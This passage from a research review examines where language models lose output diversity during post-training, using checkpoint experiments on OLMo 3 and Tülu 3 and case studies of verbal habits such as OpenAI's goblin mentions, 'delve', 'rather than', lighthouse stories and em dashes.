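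Dymetman gives a different reason for cases where a model cannot represent the optimum. A language model can easily learn to produce one correct answer word by word. Excluding every wrong answer while keeping all the right ones in their original proportions is much harder, because each word choice affects which later words are acceptable. With a small β, a simple model that is nearly always right can beat a more varied one that makes occasional mistakes.

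Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. A sequence counts as correct if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first symbol when choosing the last. At β = 0.2, the trained model gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone. The ideal solution would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. Large language models are much more flexible than this toy model, and nobody has shown how often they face the same limitation.

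Researchers disagree about whether variety is lost because of the optimum or because of the way training approaches it. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss to training implicitly minimising the reverse KL divergence, which lets a model ignore parts of its target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) similarly argues that GRPO reinforces the first successful solution instead of keeping several. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible model can match a varied target under either kind of divergence, and that the usual targets are not varied to begin with.

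The disagreement matters because the two accounts predict different effects from better training. If the optimum has one peak, a more effective algorithm will make models more repetitive, but if the optimum is varied and training misses part of it, a better algorithm should make them less repetitive. Both problems can occur together, and the experiment with 1 and 2 shows that at least some of the loss of variety comes from training itself.

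Some developers remove the penalty. Dymetman notes that recent work on RLVR has recommended this for long chains of reasoning. A model then earns the same reward whether it spreads its output over all the correct answers or repeats one, and the guarantee no longer applies. Most of the runs that settled on 1 suggest that the winning answer will often be one the starting model favoured. Models with similar starting points could therefore converge on the same answer even though no evaluator preferred it.

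### The missing numbers

Theory predicts the effect of a given gap and β, but not how large they are in the assistants people use. The available figures are consistent with anything from a slight preference to near-total dominance. In the audit that used a question about the greatest thing ever, one reward model scored "LOVE" about 0.26 above "love". If the two were equally likely before training, "LOVE" would become 1.3 times as likely as "love" at β = 1 and 13 times as likely at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, "love" would effectively disappear. Xiao and colleagues trained language models with β between 0.1 and 1, while GX-Chen and colleagues used values from 0.001 to 0.1 in the experiment with 1 and 2.

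Comparing β across projects requires knowing the scale of the rewards and the starting model. Dymetman calculates that, with rewards of 0 and 1, reaching 90% correct answers requires a β of 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

β may also change during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first project to apply RLHF to language models set a target for how far the model should move from its reference, and a controller raised or lowered β to keep it there. In such a run, a single β taken from a configuration file would not reveal how strongly the penalty held the model back.

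For most commercial assistants, outsiders don't know the score gaps between acceptable answers or the penalty the developer used. If developers release checkpoints from successive stages of training, researchers can instead measure how much variety each stage removes.

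## Where in training variety is lost: experiments on successive checkpoints

If evaluators make models repetitive, most of the variety should disappear when developers first train a model on evaluators' preferences. Outsiders can test this because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI does so for Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, and for OLMo 3, which it pretrained itself. Both start as a base model and then go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

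### An early dispute

In 2022, a writer using the name Janus reported in *Mysteries of mode collapse* that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had become oddly predictable. For example, it favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Janus suspected that RLHF was the cause, but OpenAI later revealed that it had instead fine-tuned this model on highly rated samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a post from the AI company Conjecture, then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found that it did not settle on 97.

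Commenters objected that the post measured only how predictable the next token was. A model can vary its words and still write the same kind of poem every time, and one commenter found text-davinci-003's poems much narrower than its predecessor's. Kirk and colleagues (2024) later found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one input and across different inputs, according to the summary in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

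Text-davinci-002 never went through reinforcement learning, but it was trained on samples that had earned high ratings, so it could have picked up the raters' preferences through SFT. This possibility complicates all the later experiments.

### Similarity after supervised fine-tuning

In the open pipelines, a model's answers are already similar before preference tuning begins. At every stage of training, Fortier and colleagues sent the 100 Hivemind requests to four models, fifty times each, and averaged the embedding similarity among each model's answers.

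| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The later stages raised the scores but hardly changed which requests produced the most similar answers. Rank correlations between one stage and the next ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. The paper shows one answer from each of the twelve checkpoints to the request for a metaphor about time, and all twelve answers mention a river.

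These results count against preference tuning as the main cause of repetition, but they include no scores from before SFT. Fortier and colleagues did not test base models on this set because those models do not reliably answer requests, so nobody knows how much the scores rose during SFT.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, so a score of 0.7 is weak evidence that a model is repeating its ideas. By that standard, OLMo 3 was repeating its ideas after SFT, but Tülu 3 8B was hardly doing so until DPO raised its score by almost 0.1. The comparison is rough because the two sets of answers came from different models.

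### Adding a metaphor to the training data

SFT might create these habits, or it might only expose habits the base model already has. To find out, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves so they could control every example. They used 950 examples from LIMA, a small public dataset with no requests for metaphors, and added 30 metaphors written by Claude to teach the format. None of the 30 was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons the model later favoured.

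The researchers then asked for 100 metaphors on each topic. The model most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its answers about hope were more varied. On average, the most common comparison appeared in 39% of answers. No evaluator had scored a metaphor, and the examples had not suggested any of these comparisons.

Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic and trained the model again.

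| Metaphor added once per topic | Share of answers that used it after training |
|---|---|
| The model's most common choice | 48–92% |
| The model's sixth most common choice | 1–12% |
| An implausible comparison with food | None took hold |

After training on "Time is a sandwich", the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Full fine-tuning gave similar results to the main experiment's method, which trains only a small set of added weights.

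Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT data can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. This is too strong, because in their own follow-up the sandwich metaphor took hold once they had added five to seven copies of it. Those copies made up less than 1% of the dataset, though the model went through the whole dataset 14 times. The Tülu 3 recipe has about a thousand times as many examples, so a stock phrase could easily occur in it more than seven times. The experiment does not show whether the effect depends on the number of copies or on their share of the data.

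### What base models already favour

Fortier and colleagues also tested base models directly by giving each one the beginning of a sentence, such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and letting it finish. The answers varied widely when the models had no other context, but narrowed to a few common ones when the text began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's reply might.

| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
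|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| OLMo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

Three organizations pretrained these models separately, yet all three compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. This is evidence that different models converge, whereas the similarity scores by stage measure only how much each model repeats itself.

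However, the favourite sometimes changes between the base model and the assistant. OLMo 3's base model preferred the thief, but its SFT checkpoint's printed answers use the river. Llama's favourite for language changed from a bridge to a map during the researchers' own fine-tuning. Base models seem to have several candidates, and something in later training selects among them.

The examples in a prompt can also affect how varied a base model's responses are. When the prompt gave three well-known metaphors as examples, a base model compared time to a river in 82% of its responses. With three less familiar metaphors, the river's share fell to 27% and no other comparison exceeded 16%. The base model therefore converges when the surrounding text is conventional, as it usually is for an assistant.

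Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found the same pattern with random numbers. They tested Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same institute, on 15 tasks such as rolling a die or naming a digit. For each task they tried 100 openings, including "According to my calculations, the number is" and a drum roll, and collected 2,000 valid answers per opening.

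The base models' most probable numbers depended on the opening. After SFT, the probabilities barely depended on the opening and were always close to those the base model had produced with one particular opening. DPO and RLVR then mostly raised the probability of numbers that were already common with that opening. By the final stage, those numbers' share was 1.43 times their average share in the base model for OLMo 2, and 1.28 times for Tülu 3.

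The researchers picked the matching opening after seeing the SFT results, and with 100 candidates, one was likely to come fairly close. They also found that an opening from one model's base could predict where the other model would settle after SFT. This suggests a shared cause in pretraining text, but the same institute built both assistants, so overlapping SFT data could also explain it.

### How closely each stage matches other models

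Parikh measured how much models converge at each stage of training. He gave each checkpoint the 96 one-word requests 20 times and counted how often its answer matched the most common answer among the 105 models in his census.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

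SFT produced the largest rise in all three pipelines. DPO increased it slightly in the OLMo models and reduced it slightly in Tülu. The variety of each checkpoint's own answers followed a similar pattern.

Part of the jump at SFT comes from learning to answer at all, since a base model may reply to "Name a tree" with another instruction. Parikh therefore compared the probabilities each base model gave to the panel's six or so most common answers in each category. The base models already ranked the panel's most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

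For OLMo 3.1 32B, that figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT raised the favourite's share of the candidates' probability from 0.44 to 0.58. So for most of these categories, pretraining had already made the popular answer the most likely one, and SFT made the model give it more often.

The pattern was different for "serendipity", the panel's most common answer to "Pick a word". OLMo 3.1 32B's base model never gave it in 199 valid answers, but after SFT it was the model's top answer, at 14%. DPO then cut its share to 7% and RLVR to 2%, so preference tuning moved the model away from other assistants' most common answer.

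Parikh searched OLMo's SFT data for the source of "serendipity" and found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million examples. In some of these, an assistant uses software tools, including an imaginary one that supplies random words. That tool returns "serendipity" 21 times, more often than any other word. A language model wrote the tool's replies, so one model's preference for the word may have passed to another through SFT data. However, Parikh found only a correlation, and the two smaller models never gave the word at any stage.

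### Losses at preference tuning

In other experiments, preference tuning removed a good deal of variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* covers 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks, from school maths to story writing. It measures variety as the average distance between the embeddings of 16 answers to the same prompt.

The checkpoints belong to three lineages. Think models reason at length before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety.

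| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The Think lineage lost most of its variety at SFT, when it was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, and lost little more afterward. The Instruct lineage's SFT stage started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its variety, not from the base model. Training it on answers from a wider range of sources typically restored about 40% of what had been lost. DPO then removed much of the restored variety.

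The researchers attribute the contrast to how varied each model's answers were before DPO. The Think model's answers were already so alike by then that DPO had little variety to remove.

The preference pairs also differed. The pairs for Think came from Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's and treats the stronger model's as preferred. The Instruct lineage added pairs that GPT models had judged. It lost more variety at DPO, as the evaluator explanation would predict, but the design cannot separate the effect of the pairs from that of the different starting points.

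Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers recalculated variety among correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the decline remained, but on one coding test less than 10% did, so nearly all of the decline on the coding test came from the model making fewer mistakes.

RL-Zero's 93% shows that reinforcement learning with a mechanical check doesn't have to make answers alike. But these models also improved less, solving 50% to 61% of problems on a school maths test, compared with 93% for Think. Judges liked their stories no better than the base model's.

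In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) finds that variety collapses at the DPO stage of training. Liu asked 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and collected ten answers to each. Liu counted two answers as alike if they shared enough pairs of adjacent letters, then recorded how many groups of similar answers each question produced and how often all ten answers fell into one group.

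| Pipeline | Measure | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (from Mistral 7B) | All ten answers alike | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr (from Mistral 7B) | Average number of groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3 8B | All ten answers alike | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Average number of groups | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Zephyr's preference tuning used DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers. Tülu 3's preference tuning used DPO on a dataset corrected for length bias, followed by RLVR.

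The claim that DPO removes more variety than SFT rests on Zephyr's first row, which amounts to three questions after SFT and eight after DPO. But the average number of groups fell by nearly the same amount at each stage, 0.65 in SFT and 0.62 in DPO. In Tülu 3, SFT reduced the number of groups and the later stages restored most of the loss. Liu's data therefore show that DPO can remove variety, but not that it removes more than SFT does.

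### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in their tasks and measures. The clearest example is Tülu 3 8B, which three of the studies tested, with different results for the stages after SFT.

| Study | Task | Measure | After SFT | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortier and colleagues | 100 open-ended requests | Similarity of embeddings | 0.706 | 0.807 |
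| Parikh | 96 one-word requests | Match with the panel's favourite answer | 22% | 18% |
| Liu | 200 factual questions | Groups of similarly worded answers, out of ten | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Preference tuning made Tülu's longer answers more like one another without making its one-word choices more conventional. This may be because preference tuning changes form more than content. Only a longer answer has room for a stock opening or a bulleted list, and many evaluators favour such formatting. Fortier and colleagues noticed more bold text in the final models' answers. Nobody has tested this explanation by removing the formatting from each training stage's answers and measuring them again.

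Different measures of variety can move in opposite directions on the same answers. In the Think lineage's stories, vocabulary variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, while the distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more similar as their wording became more varied. Liu's measure compares letters, so it would miss much of that change.

Answers were also more often alike when they had to be shorter. Liu also tested Qwen3-14B on a smaller set of 50 questions. With a limit of 40 tokens per answer, all ten of its answers were alike for 32% of the questions, compared with 8% when the limit was 200 tokens.

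The pipelines also use different SFT data. Two teacher models produced the examples for OLMo 3's Think lineage, which lost more variety at SFT than the Instruct lineage, whose data came from broader sources. A model that has already lost variety at SFT cannot lose much more at DPO, so which stage shows the largest drop depends partly on the order of training.

### One base model, different assistants

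Pretraining does not settle how alike models' answers are, because assistants that share a base can differ in how conventional they are. Of the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 in the census, the earlier one, v3-0324, was much more conventional than the later one, v3.2. Parikh also found that their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. The later version sometimes named Esperanto or Swahili as a language, and the Charleston as a dance.

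DeepSeek had trained v3-0324 partly on the output of its reasoning model R1, which might explain its narrow range of answers. But v3.2's lineage also includes training on model-written reasoning, so learning from another model doesn't always have this effect. The smaller gap at temperature zero suggests that v3.2's training mostly widened the range of answers it would give. Pretraining may largely determine which answers are popular, and later training may determine how strongly a model favours them.

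Strong enough training can also overturn a base model's preference. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism or collectivism. Every training example favoured the same side. They used SFT on three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

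For all six cultural differences, all three methods moved the model's default towards whichever side it was trained on, even when the original model leaned the other way. SFT needed only a small fraction of one pass through the data to do this. The new default carried over to topics left out of training and to answers in the model's own words.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that training amplifies preferences but cannot introduce them. The amount of pressure probably explains the difference. Fortier and colleagues added one odd metaphor to about 980 ordinary examples, while Dierking and colleagues made every example point the same way. An evaluator's slight preference for one metaphor exerts an amount of pressure somewhere between the two. The opposing answers in the dilemmas were also reasonable and already within the model's abilities, unlike a comparison of time to a sandwich.

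### What the open pipelines leave untested

None of the pipelines with published intermediate stages includes reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on comparisons. They use DPO for the preference stage, and those with a further stage use RLVR. The finding that later stages change little is therefore not direct evidence about the kind of training that the evaluator explanation mainly concerns.

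The difference could matter, because in reinforcement learning the evaluator keeps scoring the model's latest outputs. The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence. Continued scoring made formatting spread faster, but the small model that GX-Chen and colleagues trained on ordinary requests lost little variety.

The RLHF runs by Dierking and colleagues come closer, but their models chose between two fixed options, so the researchers could calculate the average reward exactly, without sampling answers. Their runs therefore leave out one effect of sampling, which is that a model gets more practice with answers it already gives often.

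A second problem is that SFT data can carry evaluators' preferences, because other assistants wrote much of it for both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. If a model learned habits from those assistants that evaluators had instilled in them, a comparison of checkpoints would show a loss of variety at SFT, seemingly before any evaluator was involved.

The experiment with LIMA is the best evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because a model developed strong favourites without seeing any examples on those topics. Evaluators still played some part, since Claude wrote the 30 metaphors that taught the format and scores from the Tülu 3 reward model determined which checkpoint was kept. The base models' pretraining data may also have included chatbots' output. Fortier and colleagues suggest this as a reason Qwen3's base model needed so little prompting to behave like an assistant, but they did not examine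 any pretraining text.

A drop at one stage can also come from the training method itself. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. A mechanical check identifies the correct answers but does not rank them. Suppose the starting model gives correct answer A k times as often as correct answer B. Reinforcement learning with equal rewards would ideally keep that ratio, but the ideal result of self-distillation is

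k · exp( (i(A) − i(B)) / (1 + β) )

where i is the average amount by which seeing a correct example raises an answer's log probability. Common answers supply most of the examples, and each example favours answers like itself, so A tends to pull further ahead. In a path-finding puzzle with several equally valid routes, a self-distilled model explored fewer kinds of route than one trained with GRPO.

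The open pipelines may also reduce variety too little to represent the assistants most people use. In Liu's main comparison, all ten of Qwen3-14B's answers were alike on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1% for its base model. That rise is many times larger than Zephyr's or Tülu's, but Alibaba has not published the intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders cannot tell which training stage caused it.

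## Verbal habits traced to their source

Comparing checkpoints can show when a model's answers become more alike, but it rarely identifies the preference responsible. A single odd habit is easier to trace. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the situation calls for. To trace a tic fully to an evaluator, researchers would have to show that the evaluator gave higher scores to text containing the tic, that training on those scores made it more common, and that it then reached the model people use. If several companies' models have the tic, researchers would also have to explain how they all acquired it.

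### Goblins in OpenAI's models

The most complete trace is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), about models that kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. The account gives no starting rate, so it does not show how often users saw either word.

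Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which made mentions per response about 78 times as frequent with this personality as without it. The instructions explain part of the difference, since a model told to be playful will use more whimsical metaphors.

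OpenAI then examined the rewards by having its coding agent, Codex, compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some of which mentioned goblins or gremlins and some of which did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher. This is the share of datasets, not of individual answers, and OpenAI's account omits how large the advantage was.

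The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread beyond them. During training, OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the instructions, and the two rates grew by nearly the same proportion. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so making a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

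1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. Reinforcement learning makes the word more common in the model's answers.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as SFT data.
5. Training on this data makes the model use the word even more readily.

For the fourth step, the company searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This is an example of the problem noted for the checkpoint experiments, that SFT data can carry an earlier evaluator's preference into a new model.

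OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality, even though GPT-5.5 never offered that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to limit mentions of goblins.

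The comparison of rewards is the weakest evidence because it is observational. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness, so the word itself may not have raised the reward. Researchers could test this by scoring the same answer with and without the word, as they have done with bold text and emojis. Retiring the personality doesn't settle the question either, because that removed the instructions without changing the trained network. OpenAI does not report training a model without the reward to see whether goblins stayed rare.

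The evidence also comes from the developer, and outsiders can't check it because the rewards, training data and usage records are private. Still, the timing, the concentration in one personality and the contents of the SFT data all fit the explanation. The case is a good argument that a reward's side effect can spread through one company's successive models, but it isn't evidence of spread between companies. A preference in one company's private reward would, if anything, make its models more distinctive, unless other developers trained on those models' output.

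### "Delve" and other overused words

Human raters may have similar preferences for particular words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common since 2020 without an obvious reason. They kept the 21 that ChatGPT also used more than human authors did. "Delves", for instance, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words between 2020 and 2024.

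They found that the 21 words were far rarer in news text, Wikipedia and scientific preprints than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model was probably not just reproducing the frequencies in its pretraining data. A popular theory held that "delve" came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where it was supposedly more common. They found no sign that it was more common there in a collection of regional varieties of English, although the collection holds only about a million words for most varieties.

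Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The participants showed no clear preference overall, but they disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. Some may already have associated the word with AI.

Juzek and Ward's *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested more directly whether human feedback causes word overuse. They first had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the same abstracts. The assistant used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the base model and "nuanced" 84 times as often, though the second figure is based on only one or two uses by the base model. The assistant had been through both SFT and preference tuning, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the difference. Juzek and Ward consider preference tuning the more likely cause, reasoning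 that SFT isn't known to produce overused words. The checkpoint experiments make that assumption doubtful, since SFT often changed models' word choices more than later stages did.

They then had the assistant write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts. From these they selected 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many of the words the assistant favoured and the other with few. They recruited nine in ten of their raters from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Raters preferred the version with more of these words in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that passed quality checks.

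The wordier versions' 52.4% win rate is weak evidence of a preference. It is statistically significant if every rating is treated as independent, but each person rated many pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. The paper's second analysis allows for this, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the win rate only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The direction of the preference also varied. The wordier version won 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time in the other pairs.

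Juzek and Ward had removed every version containing any of 21 notorious AI words, including "delve", so their experiment did not test it. The earlier experiment, in which people disliked "delve", is still the only one that had people rate the word.

If the 52.4% preference is real, it corresponds to a score gap of about 0.10. By the tilting formula, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the favoured version over the other by 2.6. But nobody trained a model on these ratings, so it is an assumption that the raters' preference produced the model's habit. Wu and colleagues, reviewing the 2024 study, also call the mechanism unsettled.

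### "Rather than"

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues tested more of the links for a single phrase, "rather than". It appeared about seven times as often in 2026 papers on language technology as in 2019 ones.

The researchers first checked whether evaluators favour the phrase "rather than". In two datasets with human raters, answers containing it had 37% and 24% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for length. The odds were 9% higher in Tülu 3's preference data, which GPT-4o labelled, and no higher in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. These answers may have differed in other ways that raters liked, so the researchers also tested four reward models on sentences from real papers. The models scored each original sentence and a version that replaced the "rather than" clause with one of similar length that drew no contrast.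 They scored the original higher in 67% to 71% of cases. All four models belong to the Skywork family, and the content of the replacement clauses may have affected the scores as well as their form.

Tülu 3's preference data slightly favoured the phrase, so one might have expected preference tuning to make it more common. Zamaraeva and colleagues then had the 8B model write papers from real titles and abstracts after each training stage.

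| Source of the title and abstract | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 papers | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2026 papers | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The figures, given as uses per 1,000 words, show no sign that preference tuning added the habit. Few of the generated papers contained the phrase, so the test could have missed a small effect. It is still one of the few direct tests of whether a preference in the data becomes a habit in the model.

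Commercial models use the phrase much more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol used it about twice per 1,000 words in its first drafts, and three Claude models used it between 0.7 and 1.2 times. Some raters and reward models favour the phrase, but the researchers had no access to either company's evaluators. They conjecture that a contrast looks careful in a single answer, and that comparing answers in pairs never reveals how tiresome it becomes when repeated.

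A developer's stated goals could also encourage the phrase "rather than". UltraFeedback randomly assigned instructions to the models that wrote its answers, and models told to be honest had 15% higher odds of using the phrase than models told to be helpful. Training a model to be honest might not have the same effect as instructing it to be.

There is less evidence about the source of the related pattern "not X but Y". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says RLHF is probably the decisive source, but acknowledges that this claim extrapolates from Juzek and Ward's work on single words.

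### Elias and the lighthouse

Models also repeat characters and settings. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four companies' models, using simple requests such as "Write a story". At least one of the same 11 words, which included names, jobs and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%.

The table gives uses per million words for four of the 11.

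| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | under 1 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

All four models favour the lighthouse, so that habit is shared across companies. Preferred names differ between models (Elias for Gemini, Mara for GPT and Elara for OLMo), which is closer to each model repeating itself. In published novels, "lighthouse" appears 5.5 times per million words and "Elias" 2.7 times.

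Only OLMo's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno searched it for the source. "Elara" appeared 1.2 times per million words in fiction from the pretraining data and 108 times in stories from the post-training data. For "lighthouse", the rates were 4.6 and 10.1. But OLMo uses "Elara" about 60 times as often as the post-training stories do, and "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often.

Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. The list also includes "baker", "mayor" and "librarian", so this is not a count of stories about Elias or lighthouses. The share of stories with a listed word was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

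The rise after SFT is consistent with evaluators favouring such stories, but it doesn't test whether they do. The researchers counted only the preferred answer in each preference pair. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, DPO would not have directly trained the model to favour lighthouses. No one retrained OLMo without the 3,053 stories, either. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training may steer models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the other stories, leaving harmless ones about lighthouse keepers, which would make the habit a side effect of a content policy.

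Hamilton and Mimno found where the words occur but left the cause of their dominance open. They conclude that the words' frequency in the training data cannot explain it. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde later described the finding more strongly in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), calling it "an end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno also think other companies' models probably learned from the same preference data, but nobody outside those companies can confirm this.

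Searching for a single word, as in the search that linked "serendipity" to an imaginary word generator, can miss a cause. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) searched 260,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs for recommendations of the brands that the model picks. The preferred answers named those brands three times and the rejected answers once, too rarely to teach the picks directly. Preference tuning also changed choices unrelated to brands. When OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, pesto's share rose from 5% in the base model to 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO. The model may have learned a general idea of what makes a better answer and applied it to sauces, and a search for a single word would not find that kind of cause.

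### Em dashes

The em dash is perhaps the best-known supposed sign of AI writing, and the one whose origin is least certain. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) proposes that it comes from markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, bullet points and bold type that is common on the web. In markdown, dashes often mark where one part of a text ends and another begins. According to this hypothesis, a model told to write plain prose drops the headings and bullets but can keep the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation. Post-training then makes the habit stronger or weaker.

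Freeburg measured how often 12 models from five companies used em dashes in short essays, with and without an instruction to avoid markdown.

| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words | With markdown forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| Eight human essays | 3.2 | not tested |

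These results suggest that not all models share a habit of heavy em dash use. Four of the 12 models used fewer em dashes than the average for the human essays, whose rates ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. Em dash use also fell from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, which shows that a habit can fade within one company's models.

Freeburg tested no evaluators and no training text, so the claims that the habit comes from markdown and that raters like dashes are both assumptions. In the one comparison of a model before and after post-training, em dashes decreased, contrary to the hypothesis. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four in 8,186 words, and the assistant version wrote none. Freeburg concedes that the hypothesis is hard to refute, since post-training could explain either many dashes or none. Other explanations include the many em dashes in nineteenth-century books. Freeburg also cites a post in which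 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged adjusting ChatGPT's use of em dashes to suit users, so the rate is partly the developer's decision.

### How far case reports go

A well-documented case can show that a mechanism is possible and where else to look for it, but not how much of the similarity between models the mechanism explains, because researchers choose habits that readers have already noticed. Readers notice goblins in an answer about software, but they are unlikely to report a river in a metaphor about time, even if a reward model is responsible for it.

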